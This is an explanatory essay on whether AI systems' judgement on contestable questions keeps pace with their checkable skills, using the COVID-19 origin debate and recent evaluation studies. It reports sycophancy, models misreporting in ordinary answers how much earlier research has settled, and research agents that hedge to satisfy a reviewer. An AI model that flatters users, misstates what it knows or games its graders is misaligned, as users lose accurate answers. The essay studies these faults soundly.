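# Improving the epistemic reasoning of AI systems so that it keeps pace with their capabilities

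## What does it mean for an AI system to reason well about contestable questions?

Epistemic reasoning means forming, weighing and revising beliefs in ways that tend towards the truth, and stating them with the confidence they warrant. People do it when they decide how much to trust a diagnosis or a news story. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it for their users.

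Some tasks people give AI systems are checkable, such as a sum, a formal proof, or a piece of code that must pass a test. A program or an answer key can mark the result right or wrong. Many of the others are contestable questions (researchers also call them fuzzy questions), on which informed people disagree and which no quick, agreed test settles. These can be everyday questions. In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a non-profit that funds work on AI and reasoning, picked "Are eggs good to eat?" as a test case for AI tools, partly because working out what to ask is a large part of the difficulty. AI systems have improved fastest on checkable tasks, and the worry is that their judgement on contestable questions will not keep pace.

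A lag would matter because people already act on that judgement. Models advise them on health, money and politics, carry out research, and help engineers build the next models. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) frames the concern as a contrast between "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy, and "building", which includes coding, biological research and robotics. Builders usually get quick feedback, and it is easier to tell whether a technology works than whether a forecast of its consequences was sound. AI could therefore help a society develop a dangerous technology well before it could give reliable advice on whether to release it.

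### A debate over the origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic has two competing explanations: zoonosis, in which the virus passed to people from an animal, probably at a market in Wuhan, and an escape from a laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, favoured the laboratory explanation. He had founded Rootclaim, a project that applies probability theory to disputed questions, and he offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the subject on his own, took the bet and argued for zoonosis. They debated for over 15 hours in three sessions before two judges accepted by both sides, one with a background in immunology and the other in mathematical virology. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), the fullest account of the debate, reports that both judges decided for Miller, though each could have declared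 a draw.

Six people also did a Bayesian calculation from the evidence: the two debaters, the two judges, Alexander himself and Daniel Filan, who had watched the debate. Such a calculation starts with prior odds between the hypotheses and multiplies them by a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence. The Bayes factor is the probability of that evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The highest and lowest of the six results differed by a factor of about 10²³.

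That figure depends heavily on Miller's estimate, which multiplied some twenty improbabilities together to reach odds of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ against a leak. Alexander accepted in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024) that Miller had meant this entirely as a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Without Miller, the range shrinks to about seven orders of magnitude, and among the four who had no money on the outcome, it shrinks to a factor of 50. Even a factor of 50 is large, since a factor of 16 is enough to move a person from 80% confidence in a leak to 20%.

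Most of the disagreement was about one piece of evidence. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, and about half of the 40 earliest cases had links to it. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 of the city's residents worked there, so an outbreak that began in a laboratory had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing among them. If a natural outbreak was nearly certain to begin in such a place, the Bayes factor is 10,000 in favour of a natural origin. Wilf objected that this ignores the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear at this particular market, which he put below 3%. He also thought it overconfident to put the chance under a leak below 1%, because the market was crowded and later outbreaks in China often clustered in markets. His numbers give a Bayes factor of at most 0.03 / 0.01, or 3.

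Epistemic reasoning differs from raw problem-solving ability, because the multiplication is easy and a system could do it perfectly while not knowing whether to enter 3 or 10,000. It also differs from knowledge. In his closing argument, Wilf granted that Miller probably knew more about the origins of COVID-19 than anyone in the world, but still maintained that Miller had drawn the wrong conclusion. The judges disagreed with Wilf, but his position is coherent, because a person can have all the facts and give them the wrong weights. Honesty is also distinct from epistemic reasoning, since an honest speaker that reasons badly will sincerely pass on its mistakes. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber defined "good epistemics" for AI advisers as having reliable methods of finding out what is true and avoiding self-deception, both of which concern how beliefs form.

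### The parts of good reasoning

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that she believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 75%, and says so. She will score (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if it rains and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it stays dry, so by her own lights she should expect

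0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875.

If she exaggerates and announces 90%, the two possible scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected score worsens to 0.21. She gets the best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Calibration alone is a modest achievement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score rewards forecasters who can tell them apart, but it can only be computed once the outcomes are known. After the debate, Alexander put the probability of zoonosis at 90%. Forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, a group that studies people with unusually strong forecasting records, put it at 75%. No one can compute a Brier score for either estimate, because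 the outcome isn't known.

A used-car buyer has to weigh conflicting evidence when the seller's mechanic has written a glowing report but owners of the same model complain online. She has to ask how each piece of evidence came about, and how likely she would be to see it if the car were bad. In the debate, Wilf cited a statistical analysis of samples from the market in which the DNA of raccoon dogs, the suspected carriers, ranked near the bottom for association with the virus. Wide-mouth bass, a fish that cannot catch COVID-19, ranked first, which both debaters attributed to contamination. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against the raccoon dogs, and it would have deserved just as little weight if they had ranked second.

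A good reasoner also identifies the considerations that the conclusion depends on most. Two people arguing over whether to repair or replace a boiler may realize that the answer depends on whether one part has cracked, so they can stop comparing prices and check the part. Wilf believed he had found a similar consideration in the debate over COVID-19's origin. He argued that if the cluster of cases at the market is weak evidence, the rest of the evidence points to a leak. Whether or not he was right about the rest, a useful answer to a newcomer would start with the market and explain why one side considers it strong evidence and the other doesn't, which would help far more than an accurate list of twenty considerations in no particular order.

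Reasoning well also means resisting pressure, as a doctor does when refusing antibiotics to an insistent patient with a cold. AI systems that fail to do this are called sycophantic, meaning that they tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is a risk when users ask about the origin of COVID-19, because the question has become partisan in the United States. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration took down government pages of COVID-19 information in 2025 and put up one promoting the lab-leak theory. If a model leans towards a laboratory origin for users who sound like Republicans and a market origin for users who sound like Democrats, it has erred with at least one group, and we can tell this without knowing where the virus came from.

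The last part is revising beliefs by the right amount when evidence arrives. A woman who finds her coat pockets empty should think it more likely that her keys are on the kitchen table, but she shouldn't be certain, because she may have missed a pocket. Miller made a mistake about laboratory mice during the debate and admitted it as soon as he noticed. Alexander began near 50–50 and moved a long way. Rootclaim finished the debate with a higher probability of a leak than it had started with. That looks bad, but a person can lose a debate and still be right, so whether Rootclaim reasoned badly depends on whether the new evidence justified the increase.

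### Better and worse without an answer key

The missing answer is unlikely to emerge soon. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) published the conclusions of a panel of 27 experts who had worked on the question for more than three years. They judged that the weight of available evidence suggests spillover from animals. WHO's director-general nevertheless said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration, because China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Some evidence no longer exists. According to Alexander, the Chinese authorities killed the animals at the market without testing any raccoon dogs for the virus.

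The market and laboratory explanations for COVID-19 are still not equally likely. As NPR reported in July 2026, virologists who study the origins of pandemics are much less divided than the American intelligence agencies, some of which lean towards a leak with low to moderate confidence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Forget about COVID-19's origins. Focus on preventing the next pandemic* (2026), a former epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives a judgement that fits this balance of opinion. He says that he strongly favours the market but cannot definitively rule out the laboratory. His policy advice, that governments should tighten both laboratory safety and regulation of the wildlife trade, does not depend on which explanation is right.

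Many reasoning errors can be identified without knowing the answer to the question. A popular argument for a lab leak is that investigators found 92 cases of COVID-19 from before the outbreak at the market. Alexander traced the number to researchers working with WHO, who had gone through 76,253 hospital records from late 2019, picked out 92 patients whose symptoms were compatible with COVID-19, and rejected all 92 after closer clinical review. They obtained blood from 67 of the patients, and every antibody test was negative. Anyone who still presents the 92 as hidden cases is reasoning badly, even if the virus did come from the laboratory. It is also bad reasoning to treat the blood tests as proof that there were no early cases, because the researchers drew the blood more than a year later and antibodies fade.

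Other checks concern only the structure of an argument. Miller's slide multiplied twenty small probabilities, which assumes that they are independent, yet a laboratory that made one odd choice in designing a virus would be more likely to make a second. Wilf pointed out that if an analysis contains 10,000-to-1 evidence for a leak and also 10,000-to-1 evidence for zoonosis, an extraordinary coincidence has occurred whichever is true, so a mistake in the analysis is the more likely explanation. Alexander lowered some of his numbers after hearing this.

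Checks of this kind catch bad arguments but don't provide a method for ranking good ones, and the judges were wary of treating the Bayesian calculation as one. Will van Treuren, one of the two judges, wrote that these calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity", since the intuition goes into choosing the inputs, where it is harder to see. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raises the related difficulty that somebody has to choose what counts as data, and that "lab leak" covers a range of loosely related stories, each of which would make the evidence more or less probable.

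Another problem with grading reasoning is that a grader who cannot check the conclusion may reward fluency instead. This can happen whenever people or machines grade an AI system's answers. Miller was a superb debater with a prepared slide for nearly every challenge, and Wilf complained that a live format rewarded memory and agility. Alexander doubted that a written debate would have changed the result, but the complaint is fair in general. He suggested testing Rootclaim's method by training five other people in it and seeing whether they independently reach the same answers. Agreement would not prove them right, since they could share a bias, but a method that gives its users answers several orders of magnitude apart cannot be reliable.

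### How models learn, and three ways to improve their judgement

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, including what people have written about the origin of COVID-19, sensible or not. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that outputs earning a high reward become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then use it to score millions of the first model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a number matches the answer key, but no such check exists for the origin of COVID-19.

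Scaffolding is software built around a trained model. It may run searches, call the model several times, have one copy criticise another, or keep a shared record of claims and sources. It does not change the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

The main options for improving judgement come from a short exchange in 2026. Goldhaber had published an essay on why AI advisers need sound reasoning, partly because he hoped that wise advisers would warn against a runaway acceleration of AI. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and the risks of AI, observed that models in current training learn far less from each example than humans do. They make up for it with more examples, so they fall behind where feedback is scarce. He asked whether good epistemics depended on changing this, or whether people could pursue it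 as a separate project.

Goldhaber answered that epistemics would outpace capabilities in general only if one of three things happened. The first was "changing the dynamic". The second was a significant investment in curated data and feedback on good fuzzy reasoning, meaning ratings, corrections or outcomes deliberately collected to teach it. The third was extensive scaffolding to draw better reasoning out of models that perform unevenly in these areas.

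His first phrase is a response to Dai's point about data efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example. Taken literally, it means building models that learn from a handful of cases, as people do. But what training rewards is also part of the dynamic, and developers can change it. If training rewarded flattery, a model that learned twice as much from every example would only become sycophantic sooner. Changing the reward therefore belongs under the first option too, and developers can attempt it without first solving data efficiency.

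Goldhaber was enthusiastic about curated feedback but admitted that he had no ready examples of what it might look like. He did have an example of scaffolding, a competition in which FLF set aside about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge on hard questions. The Wilf–Miller debate was one of its three test cases. Outsiders can enter such a competition because scaffolding needs no access to a model's training, whereas the other two options mostly depend on the companies that train the models, or on people who can retrain an openly available one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives some reason to think that outsiders can now build useful tools of this kind. Model quality was the central bottleneck two years earlier, but many useful tools could now probably run on existing models.

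## Is this kind of reasoning falling behind other abilities, and how can anyone tell?

As evidence of a lag, Wei Dai says that he can't give a model a paper from a field he doesn't know, have it think at length, and get a trustworthy answer about whether the paper's conclusions are reasonable. He says that any progress on this has been imperceptible, while mathematics and coding have advanced rapidly. He sees the same problem in philosophy, long-range strategy and social sciences such as economics.

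Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a more favourable estimate. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), he said models' answers to philosophical questions struck him as somewhat worse than those of doctoral students and professional philosophers, but better than those of most undergraduates.

The two views are compatible, since few people would let a good undergraduate decide whether an unfamiliar paper is sound. Both are personal judgements, and neither man scored a sample of answers or held older models to the same standard. Someone outside a field also can't easily tell a correct verdict from a wrong one, so a model could get much better at Dai's test without his noticing.

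Researchers need a way to score reasoning when there is no answer key, so that they don't have to rely on impressions. They have found several substitutes for an answer key, but each measures something slightly different from good judgement.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

If a model gives a 60% chance that COVID-19 came from the market and, in another conversation, a 55% chance that it came from the laboratory, at least one of the numbers is too high, because the chances of competing explanations can't add up to more than 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten logical rules of this kind into an automatic test. One rule is that the probability of "A or B" must be at least as high as the larger of the two separate probabilities and no higher than their sum. If A and B can't both happen, it must equal the sum.

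Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the idea to 15 models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model sixty days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. In one particularly bad case the answers included these three:

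P(between −1 and 0) = 0.4000

P(between 0 and 1) = 0.3833

P(between −1 and 1) = 0.8167

The first two ranges together make up the third, so the third probability should be 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on each range pays $1 if the return lands there, and the model's probability sets the ticket's price. A bettor can buy tickets on the two narrow ranges for 78.33 cents and sell a ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, one of the bought tickets pays the dollar that the bettor owes. If it lands outside, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way, or about 1.11 cents for each of the three tickets.

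A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists, so the largest guaranteed profit can serve as a score for incoherence. In a test of models' probabilities for next-day stock returns, the average guaranteed profit over 100 combinations of stock and date ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Every 2026 model in the test scored worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Next-day stock returns are a narrow domain, but the result is evidence against the hope that coherence improves automatically with general capability.

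A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In their test, though, the more coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and Paleka and colleagues had found a similar link among 2024 models. Making a forecaster more coherent may not make it more accurate, however. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities until they obeyed chosen rules, and it became no more consistent on the other rules and no more accurate.

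Another kind of test keeps the question fixed and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the user's stated opinion. Tests for sycophancy often take this form. Andrews and Sarkar tried a version only on GPT-OSS-120B, adding a short note from the user who wanted the forecast. In one note the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the model's forecasts significantly less coherent, and irrelevant details could raise incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism about the stock or offered an uninformed guess of 70%.

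Stability tests are easy to misread because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. Someone who feels optimistic about a stock may know something about it, which would justify a higher forecast, though not forecasts that contradict each other. A model that gave the same answer whatever users told it, even a decisive fact, would also get a perfect stability score. A fair test therefore needs some cases in which the answer should change.

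In the most hopeful result of the stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 next-day probabilities in a single request. The model could produce consistent probabilities, but it didn't when asked for them one at a time, which is how people normally ask.

### Having experts grade the arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, AI safety and politics, with ratings by human experts. The premise is that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a given objection to it succeeds. Raters scored how central the attacked point was to the text, how strongly the critique undermined it, and qualities such as correctness and clarity, then gave an overall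 score between 0 and 1. Bentham's Bulldog similarly recommends grading AI philosophers on the competence of their reasoning rather than on whether the grader agrees with their conclusions, though a sufficiently absurd conclusion is a sign that the reasoning went wrong.

One text in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The "ought" enters through the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision in an orderly analysis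 under seven headings. This is a small example of Dai's worry, because a reader who didn't already see the error would have had no reason to doubt the assessment.

Mistakes like this have become less common. Cooper and colleagues measured how often models ranked pairs of critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to errors where the human marks were far apart. Random marking gets an error of 0.173. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 got 0.152, hardly better than chance, and GPT-5, from August 2025, got 0.080. Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better. On this evidence, judgement of arguments improved a good deal in nineteen months, and Dai's "imperceptible" is too pessimistic.

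The best model, GPT-5, still fell short of the experts. On 209 critiques that two of the experts had rated, the second expert's marks differed from the first's by an average of 0.139 on a combined score, while GPT-5's differed from the first's by 0.208. Cooper and colleagues concluded that top models were starting to approach expert performance. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have shrunk since.

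One finding from Cooper and colleagues does point to a lag. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra thinking made little difference to how well models judged critiques. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on problems with checkable answers and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual ones, but they didn't test that explanation.

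The scores also depend on whose marks count as correct. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques herself, so a model's score largely measures its agreement with her. To see how much that matters, up to six raters marked the same 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They settled all but three of their large disagreements, and they agreed closely on the strength of one critique despite disagreeing about whether its conclusion was right. This is good support for the dataset's premise. Style is a harder problem, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising who wrote each critique.

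Technical problems can also look like poor judgement. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the same dataset and found that most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning, so it had to be rerun with a limit four times as high.

*MoReBench* (2025) grades models on moral dilemmas. Human experts list the points that a good analysis should include, and a language model checks each answer against the list. Models' final answers averaged 85.1% on avoiding harmful outcomes and 64.9% on the logical process of the reasoning, which was their lowest score. Results on popular tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and user preference were poor predictors of moral reasoning scores.

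This seems to conflict with the dataset of critiques, where the ranking of models looked much like their ranking in general ability. The choice of models may partly explain the conflict. Cooper and colleagues compared models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, a span over which nearly every ability improved. *MoReBench* compared leading reasoning models, which are closer in ability, so smaller differences in training could determine their order.

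A low mark on a list of required points may also mean that the model thought of a point but didn't mention it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish this from never thinking of the point. Models did the philosophers' job of writing the list of points for 100 of the dilemmas, and their lists were then checked for each of the philosophers' points. A model that lists a point when asked for criteria but leaves it out of an essay has a different fault from one that never thinks of it.

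### Testing reasoning habits

A tester can look for good and bad habits across many answers instead of grading single arguments. Forethought's *Design Sketches* calls such tests "epistemic virtue evals" and describes a future in which people choose AI systems that have passed rigorous tests for bias, sycophancy and manipulation.

Researchers increasingly ask models whether anyone has already studied a question. Zyskind (2026) tested how models answer in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, and the results bear directly on Dai's complaint. The test used 40 questions from newly accepted papers, all of which earlier work had left open. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI flagship released in September 2026, correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The ordinary answers made open questions sound partly studied and overstated what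 related papers had established. When Zyskind separately had models check the papers' full texts, they recognised most of the overstatements.

The error runs in one direction. When a question did have an answer and Zyskind supplied the papers containing it, models correctly reported it as studied in 88–100% of ordinary answers. All six leading systems he tested were more accurate when asked the narrow question directly than in ordinary answers, by 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps. So a person in Dai's position may well get an untrustworthy answer from a model that could have given a correct one. Such a model will score well on a test that asks the narrow question directly and poorly on a test of ordinary answers. Both scores would be accurate, but only the second reflects what most users get.

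Tests of habits can also mislead, because a model can show the outward signs of a virtue without having it. A model that adds "experts disagree" to every answer will look modest, even on questions where experts agree.

### Giving agents a whole research project

None of these tests covers long pieces of work, in which a researcher has to choose a direction, notice that it has failed and start again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called a shadow evaluation. The team took two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and search the web on its own. The agent couldn't look up the findings because they hadn't been published. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the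 agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further credit for experiments. The authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

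The agents searched the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. They got past every technical obstacle by themselves except a bug in the surrounding software, which the researchers patched. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents handled evidence poorly. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen,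 who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the terms used for the COVID-19 debate, the agent had given weak evidence an enormous Bayes factor.

Criticism didn't help the agents much. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One human grader, David Africa, described the result as "dense and heavily hedged". A test that rewarded visible caution might have scored these papers highly. The reviewer's rejections are also weak evidence that it can judge papers well, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

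Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement, which may have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. But the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw much the same failures, so a single poor model or program is unlikely to be the cause.

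A more serious doubt is that the failures may have had little to do with the absence of an answer key. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which any program can check, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Epoch, a research group, in which leading models kept notes on what they had learned from a complex board game and still didn't improve over 30 attempts, even though the game was scored. Some of what looks like poor judgement may be a general difficulty with long, unfamiliar work, or with learning from a few tries, the weakness in data efficiency that Dai had raised.

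Even so, agents have done much better on checkable work in the same field. Kirgis and colleagues list several 2026 experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed numerical target, such as improving the training of a small language model or using weaker models to train a stronger one. In an earlier trial by the same team, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app. But the best mark was 2 out of 6 when agents had to decide what would count as an answer and whether the evidence supported it.

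*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two kinds of work. The researchers had models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies to see whether the original findings reappeared, and concluded that models could help screen research for problems but couldn't replace expert judgement. This covers the more checkable half of what Dai wants, but a study's figures can be reproduced perfectly even when its design can't support its conclusion.

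More expert verdicts will come from the first AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised with money from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to explain in a separate report how they had produced it. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. First prize is $3,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The winning essays will show how good AI philosophy can be when motivated people guide it and choose what to submit, which may be far better than what a model writes when someone simply asks it a question. They can't show a trend, because there was no earlier competition to compare them with.

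### Is the gap widening?

The evidence supports a gap in long, open-ended work, at least in AI research in mid-2026. It doesn't establish that the gap is widening, because these studies don't measure both rates of improvement on a common scale. For example, nobody can say whether a fall in ranking error from 0.152 to 0.080 is faster progress than a given rise in a mathematics test score.

There is little evidence that this reasoning has stagnated on short questions. The dataset of critiques shows clear improvement up to August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Zyskind's direct question, which leaves little room for improvement. The coherence results are less encouraging, but they cover only one narrow subject at one point in time.

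Of these studies, only Zyskind's finds a gap that grows with capability, between what a model can judge and what it tells the user. The study used 40 questions and compared different models rather than tracking progress over time. If the result holds more widely, Dai's experience of little progress and the rising scores on expert-rated arguments could both be accurate, because better judgement would often not show up in the answer. That would be bad for users today but easier to fix than a missing ability. When Zyskind assembled a fixed answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers, GPT-6 Astra's rate of plainly reporting open questions rose from 8% to 95%.

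There is no comparable fix yet for the failures in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 revise the agents' instructions and software after watching pilot runs fail, but the revisions didn't address the main problems. Pilot runs without extra thinking produced poorer literature reviews and much worse writing, but the errors of judgement were the same with or without it. Repeating the exercise on fresh papers with each new generation of models would show whether this gap is growing. Ideally, some human-written papers would be mixed in so that the graders don't know which is which. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs on a larger set of papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

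## Why does training improve checkable skills faster than judgement?

One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a question to which the developers already have the answer, such as a competition mathematics problem. In a widely used version of the method, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, set out in full, the model writes a group of attempts at the same question. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

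score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the words in the correct attempts more likely and the words in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

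A model can write eight attempts at explaining the origin of COVID-19, but a grading program has no confirmed answer to compare them with. Developers could use the view most virologists hold as the answer, which would teach the model to repeat that view. They could also ask people to grade the attempts, but that risks rewarding whatever the graders like to hear.

Even a definitive answer would be of limited use for training. Suppose newly released records proved that the virus came from the market. Training would reinforce every attempt that ended with "market", including any that got there by counting the same evidence twice. Bad reasoning will often pick the right one of two possible answers by luck, but it rarely produces the exact number that solves a hard mathematics problem. The developers would also have gained only one question, whereas they can get thousands of mathematics problems.

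### The argument from scarce feedback

Wei Dai thinks judgement lags because models need more data than people do to learn. Developers compensate by training on more examples, but they can get enough only where feedback is fast and easy to get, as in games, mathematics and coding, so fields such as philosophy and long-range strategy fall behind. Dai expects companies to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to every field that allows it, including the hard sciences and technology research, while the rest continue to lag.

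Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, defends the claim about data efficiency in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Patel estimates that models get close to a million times as much data as a person, and even 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times as much.

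One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes, so our genes can't be storing that much learned knowledge. Another is that the comparison leaves out what people see and hear besides language. Including it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are no less intelligent.

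Larger models learn more from the same data, but Patel argues that size alone would not close the gap. The argument relies on the standard equations for how models improve with scale, which treat limited size and limited data as separate sources of error. Under these equations, even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for a given performance only about tenfold.

These replies are fairly convincing, although the one about the genome shows only that people don't inherit finished knowledge. Patel thinks they may inherit good rules for learning. That would explain why people learn so much from so little, but they would still have that advantage.

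A comparison that starts after pretraining is more relevant than one that starts from birth, though, because developers apply RLVR to models that have already read an enormous amount. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8% with 5,000 problems and less than three hours on one machine. A keen student might work through as many problems, but wouldn't need to attempt each one about a dozen times, as the model did. Patel says companies pay hundreds of experts to write example solutions and grading criteria for each professional skill. An experienced programmer doesn't need hundreds of experts to learn a new language. So people probably do learn more per example than even a pretrained model, but the gap may be far smaller than a millionfold.

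### How much can one attempt teach?

When a model learns only whether an attempt passed, the result carries little information. The usual unit is the bit, which is the amount revealed by a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass/fail result reveals at most 1 bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, a success reveals 6.64 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and a failure reveals 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt. Showing the model the correct answer, to which it had given a 1% chance, could have taught it 6.64 bits from that one example.

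Each attempt can also be very long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares pretraining with reinforcement learning. During pretraining, a model learns from every token, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits of information for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens to solve a hard mathematics problem, or a million to complete a long software task, before it gets a single bit. Ord concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning offers between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining.

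Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment almost never is. He still thinks the difference between the figures is big enough to matter. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from using 100 times more computing when the model answers.

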